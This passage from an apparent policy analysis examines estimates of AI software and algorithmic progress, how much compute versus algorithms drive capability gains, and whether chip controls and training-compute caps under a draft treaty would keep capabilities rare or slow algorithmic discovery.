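Scher's estimate describes catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed to reproduce a capability falls after someone first achieves it. Frontier progress is how much software advances improve the most capable models, given the compute their developers have. Catch-up can be much faster because later developers know the capability is achievable, have often read about how to achieve it, and can train on the first model's outputs. The first model may also have used more compute than it needed.

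Frontier progress is harder to measure. To know how much software has contributed since 2020, researchers would have to train a model with today's compute and 2020 methods, which no one has done. Instead, they train small models with the old methods and extrapolate.

A government that wants to keep a capability rare should mostly worry about the catch-up rate, while one that wants to preserve a lead needs to know the frontier rate. But the catch-up rate applies only after someone has built the first model with that capability. If an international ban prevented that, a hidden developer would have no stronger model to copy and no proof that the approach works, so a rate closer to frontier progress would better predict how long the capability would stay out of reach.

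Ho reviewed the full range of published estimates. For pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, they range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including their margins of error. Ho's best guess for all training is 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. This guess is higher than the 2024 estimate partly because it includes post-training, the later stage in which developers train models on examples and feedback to follow instructions and reason. Few companies publish how much compute they use for post-training, so researchers can't estimate its contribution properly. Ho calls Whitfill's objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" but thinks progress of several-fold a year is still likely, because very different methods support it.

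If efficiency improves tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should have been about a million times as efficient as OpenAI's GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho doubts that new algorithms alone could explain a gain that large, because the two designs are not that different. Ho thinks better data probably explains most of it, and that some older inventions became more valuable as developers scaled up.

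Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, reaches a much lower figure for algorithms in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from the same month. Byrnes sorts improvements into five groups:

- better core learning algorithms, such as new network designs
- methods that let a model handle longer texts
- engineering that gets more out of particular hardware
- better data, including the outputs of stronger models
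- changes that add abilities instead of saving compute, such as training a model to reason or to process images

Byrnes estimates that the efficiency of core learning algorithms has risen less than tenfold since 2018, or roughly 30 percent a year, excluding the transformer and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data. Engineering can save a lot of money, but its gains are limited because no chip can run faster than its peak speed.

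As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less after seven years. Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold fall might consist of 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from engineering and 8-fold from better data. Only the algorithms and data reduce the number of operations needed, by 40-fold in total or about 1.7-fold a year. The split is a guess, Byrnes stresses that he has never trained a language model, and GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. But the 600-fold total is fairly solid, and it is hard to reconcile with software progress of 10-fold a year.

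Byrnes also warns against counting the same improvement twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and difficulties in connecting them cut their average speed from 60 to 40 percent of peak. Its engineers then bring the speed back to 60 percent. The company may call this a 1.5-fold gain from software, but counting the additional chips at full value already includes that gain. This kind of engineering helps a developer whose chips are limited by export controls, but not one trying to stay under a training compute threshold, because the training run still takes as many FLOP.

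The most recent estimate is also fairly low. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October by the research organisation GovAI, combines four measurements into a rate of efficiency progress equivalent to about 2.5-fold a year. Half the weight goes to the fall in compute needed to run models, because Tadepalli wants to know how many automated researchers a given stock of chips could support. The rest goes to three estimates based on training, one of which excludes all improvements that depend on scale and gives only about 9 percent a year. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty in Tadepalli's model of whether AI research could start to accelerate itself, more than knowing everything else in the model would.

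| Source | What it estimates | Central figure per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training compute for a fixed place on a capability scale | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | Catch-up, forecast for 2026 | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI | All training, Ho's best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Tadepalli | Training and running models, pooled | 2.5-fold | 1.5 to 7.5 |

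The ranges are not strictly comparable, since some are 95 percent intervals and others are 80 percent intervals based on judgement, but they overlap between 2-fold and 7.5-fold. A policy that only works if software progress is slower than 2-fold a year therefore carries considerable risk, as does one based on the assumption that chip controls will be useless within two years.

### What made the best models better?

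Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, divide the credit more finely. They wanted to know how much of a model's performance comes from compute, how much from methods that everyone shares, and how much from techniques that only its developer has. They gathered 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and compared their scores on MMLU-Pro, the test of knowledge and reasoning. For each model i, they fitted

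ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β_c × log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the model's score, adjusted for lucky guesses, and c is its training compute, calculated with the 6 × N × D rule. The term δ depends only on the model's release period, so it captures progress shared across developers. The term ν depends on the developer, and ε is the remainder, such as the effect of an unusually good or bad training run. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, which the researchers use because scores can't rise above 100 percent.

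The fitted value of β_c is 0.79, so a model that scores 30 percent would score about 49 percent with ten times as much compute. Dividing the other terms by β_c converts them into powers of ten of compute. Models from the last period had log-odds 0.69 higher than equally large models from the first, so shared progress between those periods was equivalent to about a 7.5-fold increase in compute (10^(0.69/0.79) ≈ 7.5). The middles of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so this is a little over threefold a year, close to Ho and colleagues' estimate from entirely different data.

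Mertens and colleagues examine progress at the frontier by comparing the best model in the first period of their data, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30 to 85 percent, while training compute grew about 5,000-fold, from 10^23.9 to 10^27.6 FLOP. They attribute between 80 and 90 percent of performance at the frontier to compute. The growth in compute alone would have raised the log-odds of the score by 2.9, more than the actual increase of 2.5. Shared progress added 0.7 and OpenAI's advantage over Meta added 0.3, but GPT-4.5 was less efficient than OpenAI's other models, which subtracted 1.3.

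They then hold the score fixed. In January 2023, the smallest model from a major developer that scored at least 15 percent took 10^23.1 FLOP to train. By the end of the period, another such model took 10^21.4 FLOP, 50 times less. Shared progress and developers' own techniques contributed about equally to this fall. With small developers included, the fall was about 8,000-fold.

These results are compatible because they measure different things. A company at the frontier uses new methods and additional compute together, and its compute grew far more than its efficiency. Someone reproducing an old score has no reason to use more compute than before, so that comparison excludes growth in compute by design and all the improvement comes from software. Compute can therefore be the main obstacle to building the world's best model but only a minor obstacle to building one that was impressive two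 years ago.

The smaller model probably needed more compute than the 50-fold figure suggests. Nvidia made this model, Minitron 4B, by cutting down a larger model and retraining the smaller version on the original's outputs. The compute count for Minitron 4B covers only the retraining.

Compute may also deserve less than 80 to 90 percent of the credit at the frontier. OpenAI has not said how much compute GPT-4.5 took, so Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate. When they removed all such estimates, compute was still the largest contributor. A more serious problem is that the comparison starts with Llama 2 70B, which was not the best model of its time, since OpenAI had released GPT-4 four months earlier. Compute for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, which would be about 9-fold over the 19 months between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, not 5,000-fold. If compute had grown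 9-fold and shared progress had still been worth 7.5-fold, the two would have contributed almost equally.

The estimate of shared progress also depends heavily on which models are included. The coefficients imply about 50-fold shared progress over the period among the 61 largest models from major developers, but less than 2-fold among the 61 smaller ones. Mertens and colleagues left out models that reason before answering because they had no data on inference compute. Adding the ten such models in their collection made the frontier look less dependent on training compute, but training compute was still the largest factor.

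The paper's evidence on developers' own techniques, which it calls "secret sauce", is mixed. The major developers all got more out of their compute than small ones did, by factors from 2.3 for DeepSeek to about 60 for Microsoft. But models from the same company also differed greatly. After accounting for release dates, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Much of the variation therefore comes from differences in how specialised the models are and from training runs that go badly, rather than from secrets that a rival could steal.

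### The share depends on the accounting

Since compute and software multiply, their growth rates can be compared by taking logarithms. If training compute grows c-fold a year and software progress is g-fold, then

compute's share = ln(c) / (ln(c) + ln(g))

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) attributes the roughly fourfold yearly growth in compute for the largest training runs to increases of about 1.5-fold in price-performance and 2.5-fold in investment. At that fourfold rate, compute's share of progress is 56 percent if software improves threefold a year and 38 percent if it improves tenfold.

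Growth in compute may also change. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Total capacity is not the same as the size of the largest training run, but it shows what would happen to the shares if training compute grew more slowly:

| Software progress per year | Compute's share if compute grows 4-fold | Compute's share if compute grows 2.6-fold |
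|---|---|---|
| 1.13-fold (threefold with Whitfill's correction) | 92% | 89% |
| 3-fold | 56% | 47% |
| 10-fold | 38% | 29% |
| 60-fold | 25% | 19% |

People who say that AI progress is "mostly compute" or "mostly algorithms" are therefore choosing a row of this table, usually without saying so. Direct estimates of the split are near the middle. Tadepalli cites an estimate that software accounts for 46 percent of the growth in the length of tasks that models can complete, with a range of 31 to 71 percent. A calculation from the capability index gives 52 percent, and one from Ho and colleagues' rate gives 40 percent.

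These shares don't measure how well chip controls work, because a freeze on compute can cut a rival's effective compute by the same factor whatever compute's share is. Suppose a government freezes a rival's training compute for a year in which that compute would otherwise have grown fourfold. The rival ends the year with a quarter of the effective compute it would have had, whether software progress is threefold or tenfold. The time lost does depend on software progress. At threefold progress, effective compute would have grown 12-fold over the year, and the fourfold loss equals 6.7 months of that growth. At tenfold progress, it equals 4.5 months. Compute's share is the fraction of a year's progress that the rival loses to the freeze. These figures assume that the rival's software improves just as quickly without the new chips.

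Compute's share of AI progress is almost useless to a government trying to keep a capability rare. If frontier companies doubled their investment in chips, that share would rise, but a small group with 16 chips would wait just as long as before to get the capability.

### Why falling prices are a different measure

People often cite the falling price of AI as evidence of software progress. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026, for Epoch AI) estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The cost falls fastest, 75-fold a year, when a level of performance is new, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a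 year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competitors match it.

This is the price of using a finished model, which depends on profit margins and hardware as well as software, and is weak evidence of how much compute training takes. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate software's contribution. They calculated the cost of running each model on a test by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the price per token, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. For the cheapest models at each level of performance, this cost fell 5- to 10-fold a year.

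They then looked only at models with published weights. Any company can offer these to customers, so competition should keep the price close to the cost of running them. After they also divided out the improvement in hardware, the remaining gain was about threefold a year. Ho and colleagues also found a threefold gain, but the match is mostly a coincidence because their figure describes training models, not running them. Byrnes thinks running costs have fallen largely because companies train small models to imitate their best ones.

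Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on these tests has meanwhile risen between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. When they held the cost of the test constant, performance on the science questions improved only about half as fast. Some of the apparent progress at the frontier therefore comes from additional inference compute, which training-based estimates leave out.

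Cheaper use and cheaper training have different consequences for chip controls. When a model becomes cheaper to run, a country with few chips can serve more people with it, and a criminal who has obtained the weights can do more with a small budget, but neither gets closer to training their own model. Models can even become cheaper to run because developers spend more on training. Developers often train a small model on far more data than would be efficient if training were their only expense, because they save money each time someone uses it. According to an estimate that Tadepalli cites, developers can cut inference compute tenfold this way by spending 10 to 100 times as much on training.

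## Do better algorithms help developers who have few chips?

Some better algorithms give the same proportional gain to a university with 16 chips and a company with 100,000. Others help little in a small training run and a great deal in a large one, so their benefits go mostly to developers who already have many chips. The simplest way to count software progress assumes that every improvement is of the first kind.

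### Parallel and diverging curves

Suppose a researcher trains models of increasing size with an old method, subtracts the unavoidable minimum loss E from each model's loss, and plots the remainder against training compute on logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a downward-sloping straight line. A better method produces a lower line. The horizontal distance between the lines shows how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one, which researchers call the compute-equivalent gain.

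If the lines are parallel, the gain is the same everywhere: a method that halves the compute needed for a tiny model also halves it for the largest. If the new line is steeper, the lines diverge and the gain grows with compute. In symbols, with C for compute:

Old method: L − E = A × C^(−a)

New method: L − E = B × C^(−b)

Gain = (A/B)^(1/a) × C^(b/a − 1)

In the last line, C is the compute used with the new method. When a and b are equal, the exponent is zero, so the gain is constant.

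Most estimates of software progress assume that better algorithms raise capability by the same amount at every level of compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, for example, measures progress as a rise in the line that relates capability to compute, and holds the line's slope fixed. The paper acknowledges that better algorithms might change the slope instead, but leaves that question for future work.

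### Rebuilding the estimate from its parts

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Ho and colleagues' estimate implies that language-model algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. If a steady flow of inventions produced that gain, removing the inventions from a modern model should eliminate it.

The researchers began with a Transformer of 3.6 million weights. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Most replacements had little effect. An older activation function, the formula that each artificial neuron applies to its input, raised the compute requirement by 17 percent, and an older way of encoding word order raised it by 44 percent. Different schedules for slowing down learning during training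 changed it by less than 5 percent. Moving the step that keeps the network's internal numbers in a manageable range had the largest of these effects, an increase of 87 percent.

The gains also overlapped. When the researchers reverted four components at once, multiplying the separate effects predicted a 3.55-fold loss of efficiency, but the actual loss was 1.33-fold. They then compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. Multiplying the separate effects predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run even worse than it did in a Model T because the rest of the car doesn't suit it. Swapping one part therefore exaggerates how much that part contributed.

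The researchers added estimates from other studies for several inventions the experiments left out: twofold for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of a model's weights on each token; threefold for better datasets; and 1.6-fold for better ways of dividing text into tokens. This brought the total at small scale to about 76-fold, or 1.5-fold a year over eleven years. The 22,000-fold figure is 290 times larger.

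### An advantage that grows with compute

To find the missing gains, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million weights. Loss fell faster with compute for the Transformers, with an exponent of 0.093 against 0.067 for the LSTMs. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach a lower loss. By the formula above, these exponents imply that the advantage grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. A Transformer with 2017-style components had an exponent of 0.089, so later refinements reduced the loss at a given amount of compute but barely changed how fast it fell as compute grew.

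The other change whose value grew with scale corrected the balance between model size and data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended spending most additional compute on larger models and relatively little on more data. DeepMind's Chinchilla study showed in 2022 that model size and data should grow at similar rates. Following the earlier advice wasted almost no compute at 10²⁰ FLOP, but the waste increased as training runs grew.

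Gundlach and colleagues extended both trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a 2023 compute budget. At that scale, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers gives a 352-fold gain, the correction 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold. The two scale-dependent changes, the switch and the correction, make up 88 percent of the total when measured in logarithms, which turn multiplied gains into sums. Ho and colleagues' figure is 6.5 times this total. Better data, many small inventions or an error in the exponents might explain the difference.

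### Measured progress without new algorithms

These results mean that software progress can appear to continue for years after the last important invention. Steven Byrnes gives a simplified example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Suppose developers switch to Transformers in 2018 and afterwards change only the amount of compute. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times larger at 2025's scale than at 2018's, the usual way of measuring progress will show a further tenfold improvement in algorithms, or almost 40 percent a year, even though the algorithms have stayed the same.

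The measured rate therefore depends on which old algorithm researchers use for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with more and more compute. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so the growth rate by that comparison is zero.

A government trying to keep a capability rare should compare new methods with the ones developers already use, because the compute needed for a fixed capability falls only when someone finds a better method. Once every developer has adopted Transformers, the growing advantage of Transformers over LSTMs doesn't help developers with small clusters reach that capability. Headline rates of algorithmic progress that include this growing advantage make capabilities seem to spread faster than they do.

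### Who gains from a steeper curve?

A steeper curve makes a lead in compute more valuable. If a leader again has eight times its rival's compute, the rival's loss above the minimum is 15 percent higher than the leader's with the LSTM exponent. With the Transformer exponent, it is 21 percent higher, even though both developers have the new method. With LSTMs, the leader would need 18 times its rival's compute to open the same gap. Fogelson and colleagues point out that in their model, a steeper curve has the same effect as faster growth in the leader's spending. The leader pulls ahead more quickly, but the gap still closes eventually in any capability that has a ceiling.

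Very small developers benefit much less from better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give in that time. If the slow small-scale rate of 1.5-fold a year applied to a developer with the 16 unmonitored chips that the draft treaty would allow, that developer would need 15 years to reach a capability that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP, instead of the 5.6 years implied by threefold annual progress.

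That is too reassuring, because the 1.5-fold rate describes training runs that take one of the 16 chips seconds or minutes. All 16 running for a year supply about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, some 15 times the 2023 budget in the study's extrapolation. A group with that much compute would already get most of the Transformer's benefit.

Large gains seem to be rare, which is the better reason to expect a longer wait. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by the research group Forethought in August 2026, applies this to caps on the size of training runs. Using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' study, it estimates that efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months, instead of every seven, if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Almost all of that slower progress would still have come from the switch to Transformers. The draft treaty assumes that the compute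 required falls threefold a year, so a cap might stay effective for longer than the treaty's drafters expect.

But a scale-dependent invention could also abruptly end the wait for developers with few chips. Suppose a new design beat the Transformer by as much, at every scale, as the Transformer beats the LSTM. If the fitted lines held that far, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would need only about 2 × 10²² FLOP with the new design, which 16 chips could supply in about six weeks. A company that used the new design with 10²⁶ FLOP would get a compute-equivalent gain about 11 times larger than the small cluster's. The exact numbers mean little this far from the data, but the example shows why scale-dependence does more to preserve a leader's advantage than to keep capabilities rare, since the invention that helps the leader most can also let developers with few chips reach what was previously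 the frontier.

### Testing methods at two sizes

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) sorted individual methods into two groups. They call a method compute-independent if it helps about equally at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps a lot at high compute but helps little or even hurts at low compute. They estimated each method's gain from published results, then tested five methods on small versions of GPT-2. A gain below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

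| Method | Classification | Gain estimated from published results | Measured gain, 50 million weights | Measured gain, 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20–50 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7–11 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
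| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Last three combined | Independent | – | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sparse attention lets each token refer back to only some of the earlier ones, and multi-query attention saves memory when the finished model runs. Both harmed the smaller model and were almost neutral in the larger one, as expected of compute-dependent methods. But neither gain exceeded 1, so the experiments never showed a compute-dependent method helping. The large gains in the table come from comparisons between published models, which often differ in other ways. For instance, the 11-fold figure for mixture of experts is the chip-hours of Llama 3.1-405B divided by those of DeepSeek-V3, but DeepSeek also used different chips and several other new methods.

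Unexpectedly, the combined gain from the compute-independent methods fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Sanderson and colleagues stopped training after 50,000 steps, whereas a full run of the larger model would take about 600,000. If the decline is real, these methods help small developers more than large ones.

Henry Josephson, a member of the team, argued more strongly for the importance of scale in an Epoch AI essay, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025). He attributes perhaps 99 percent of the cumulative gain to compute-dependent advances but shows no calculation. Multiplying the team's estimates from published results and comparing them on a logarithmic scale gives 86 to 89 percent, close to Gundlach and colleagues' 88 percent. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the Transformer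 dominates both calculations.

Josephson concludes that hardware controls will slow progress but probably won't stop it, because compute-independent improvements will keep accumulating. Both works cite DeepSeek-V3 as evidence that good algorithms can make up for limited hardware. Yet Josephson notes that the model's most important methods work best at scale, and its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, about 20 times what 16 chips provide in a year. DeepSeek-V3 therefore shows what algorithms can do for a company that has fewer chips than the leaders but still far more than a developer with only a few.

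### How far do the experiments reach?

The largest runs in Gundlach and colleagues' scaling experiments used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, about four minutes on one H100. The 2023 budget is about 100,000 times larger, so a small error in slope produces a large error in the estimated gain. When the researchers varied the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction, keeping the measured result at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Their abstract at the ICML machine-learning conference gave 6,930-fold, about twice the revised figure. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every variation, so that conclusion is more reliable than any particular total.

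The slopes may also favour Transformers unfairly. Researchers have spent years learning how to train Transformers at large scale, but few have studied how LSTMs scale. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each design, and they acknowledge that a more thorough search might find settings that make LSTMs scale better.

The biggest omission is data, which Ho and Byrnes both think may explain more of recent progress than new algorithms do. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test any datasets. They based their threefold allowance for data on the spread among most older web datasets in one large comparison. The researchers who ran that comparison reported a tenfold gain for their own new dataset. It is also unclear whether better data favours large developers. Forethought cites research in which filtering out poor text helped at low compute, but the benefit faded as compute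 grew, until it was best not to filter at all.

Post-training, however, could favour developers with many chips. Developers now improve models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, rewarding the attempts that succeed. A model too weak to solve any of the problems gets no reward and learns nothing. Forethought adds that small models trained this way seem to stop improving much earlier than large ones, and thinks the technique probably favours scale. Nobody has measured how its gain changes with compute. Mixture-of-experts designs may favour scale too. Gundlach and colleagues treat them as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites a study that found a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP, rising with compute.

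### Would scarcity redirect research?

Even if past algorithms favoured scale, future ones might not. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts the finding that past progress was biased towards large runs, and sets out an extreme version of it:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. Better algorithms raise capability only while A is smaller than T. Once A reaches T, the capability of a developer with no additional compute stays at T². Under these assumptions, a country that lost access to new chips would eventually stop advancing.

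The economists offer another explanation for the same history. Developers expected to have much more compute every year, so they looked for methods that would use it well and had little reason to look for methods suited to small runs. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that research responds to incentives, including the price and scarcity of resources. A lasting shortage of chips would change the incentives, and researchers might then find algorithms that make much better use of small runs. The paper notes that academic labs already do this to some extent.

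Some evidence suggests that small models improve faster when developers direct effort at them. The same paper reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. That is much faster than Gundlach and colleagues' small-scale rate of 1.5-fold, although training time also falls when engineers use chips more efficiently. Some of the work on small models takes place in an open contest to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small relative of GPT-2. Based on interviews with contributors, the paper estimates that each further 1 percent of speed costs about $2,500 in labour, which is trivial compared with the cost of a frontier training run.

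However, many university researchers have worked with few chips for years, and none of the small-scale improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested comes close to the Transformer's effect at large scale. This might be because no small-scale improvement that large exists, or because the field has mostly rewarded methods that the large companies can use.

The answer matters most for long-lasting policies, because a company has much more reason to redesign its research around scarcity if it expects to be short of chips for a decade than if it expects new ones next year. An international ban on large training runs would give every AI researcher that reason at once, so the slow progress of small models in the past is least reliable as a guide to their progress under such a ban.

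## Does restricting chips also slow the discovery of better algorithms?

The formula for how long a capability stays rare assumes that chip controls don't affect the rate of software progress. But researchers test new algorithms on chips, so a chip shortage might slow their research too. If a shortage cut software progress from threefold to twofold a year, it would take nine years instead of 5.6 before 16 unmonitored chips could train a model that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP.

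### Why research needs chips

A better algorithm often begins as a small change to some code. Researchers test the change by training one model with it and one without it. Most changes are useless, and those that help a small model must be tested again on larger ones, because the benefit may disappear. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other ideas, such as training a model to reason at length, probably help only larger models, so researchers limited to small ones might discard them.

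Companies spend far more on this kind of work than on training the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the two for OpenAI and for two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, which disclosed their spending when they went public in Hong Kong. They estimated the cost of the Chinese companies' final runs from the FLOP used to train each released model and assumptions about how fast the chips ran and what they cost to rent.

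| Company | Period | Spending on R&D compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest paid for experiments, for generating training data and for models that the companies never released. These shares measure spending, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the FLOP is probably smaller. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a rough estimate for one video model. Without that model's family, its share would be about 12 percent, close to those of the other two companies.

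More recent figures are less detailed. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, with most going to R&D and less than a third to serving customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and serving customers. If final training runs still took only a tenth of R&D compute, experiments and related work used about 45 percent of OpenAI's total.

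A company that follows the leaders should need fewer experiments, because the leaders' work shows it which ideas succeed. MiniMax's high share of spending on final runs fits this prediction but Z.ai's share doesn't, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that these followers still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so learning from the leaders evidently doesn't replace their own testing. A country under export controls therefore needs chips even to adopt methods that others have already found.

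### What 36 innovations cost to develop

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) was the first attempt to use data to estimate how many chips a discovery takes. Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3, including those that came from the models' predecessors. Both companies had described their training in unusual detail. For each innovation, Barnett added up the FLOP used to train every model for the paper that introduced it, including the versions trained to see which parts mattered. Barnett also recorded the combined speed of the researchers' hardware where that information was available.

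The experiments behind the Transformer took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips. One H100 could repeat them in little more than a day. Multi-token prediction, a 2024 method that trains a model to predict several tokens at once, took 3.85 × 10²³ FLOP, the highest figure on the list and almost 10,000 times as much as the Transformer experiments. ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's memory across many chips, took a negligible number of operations but needed hardware as fast as 50 H100s.

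ZeRO is one of nine innovations on the list that used almost no FLOP. Most of these perform the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers only have to run enough steps on enough chips to show that the method is faster. They don't have to train a whole model to show that the result is as good.

Among the other 27 innovations, the FLOP used in experiments grew 2.53-fold a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.86 to 3.38. Hardware speed grew 2.14-fold a year. Compute per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold a year over the period, so researchers were spending more as well as taking advantage of cheaper chips.

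Barnett then asked which innovations would have been possible under a cap on research compute. A government could cap the number of operations each developer may use, for example at 10²¹ FLOP a month, or the speed of the hardware each may own. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, and so would a cap at eight H100s. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states, which already have enough hardware for this kind of research.

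The 16 H100s that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored supply about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year. Of the 36 innovations in Barnett's list, 35 used less than that. The experiments for all 36 used about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, less than a quarter of the compute used to train Apertus. Several would still have been impractical on 16 chips because they needed hundreds at once, but these were mostly methods for coordinating large clusters, which a developer with 16 chips has no use for.

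However, all eight innovations from 2024 used more compute than GPT-2's training did, so the half that the cap would have allowed are all older. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will use hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s and, excluding those that need almost no operations, 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen H100s would take five years to perform that many operations. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress, even though they are 10 to 100 times lower than what frontier training used in 2025.

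### What the count leaves out

Barnett's totals cover only published experiments on ideas that succeeded. They omit failed ideas, preliminary trials and most of the later work showing that a method still helped in large models. The omitted compute could be very large. In 2024, OpenAI spent $4.5 billion on R&D compute other than final runs, though much of that went to other things, such as generating data. At $2 per chip-hour and a quarter of peak speed, $4.5 billion would have bought about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than a thousand times the total for all 36 innovations.

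It is possible to test how much the omission matters by multiplying every innovation's compute by the same factor and comparing it again with the 16 chips:

| True compute relative to published experiments | Innovations, out of 36, that 16 H100s could supply in a year |
|---|---|
| Equal | 35 |
| 10 times as much | 25 |
| 100 times as much | 21 |

Even at 100 times the published figure, 21 innovations, more than half, remain within reach, but these include the nine with negligible FLOP. The table assumes that each innovation gets the whole cluster for a year, so it shows which discoveries are possible, not how many a small group would make. A group with 16 chips that had to try 50 bad ideas for each good one would progress slowly.

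The result for eight H100s is less well supported than the one for GPT-2's compute. Barnett found hardware figures for only 23 of the innovations, including just two of the twelve that used the most FLOP. The other ten probably ran on large clusters, so the true share that a hardware cap would have blocked is likely higher than half.

Barnett also had to leave out any discoveries that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have kept secret, and these companies work at the largest scales. The list excludes post-training too, which used much less compute than pre-training when Barnett wrote, but its compute use has grown quickly since developers began training models to reason.

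These omissions all understate how much compute research needs, but the researchers in Barnett's sample had no strong reason to save compute. Under a cap, they could run smaller experiments, abandon unpromising ones sooner, and switch to ideas that need less compute. A cap could therefore have prevented more or fewer than half of the innovations. Barnett's list does show that researchers can demonstrate a valuable idea with very little compute. A cap on chips is much more likely to slow the search for such ideas, and the work of making them reliable at scale, than to stop discovery.

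### When chips do the research

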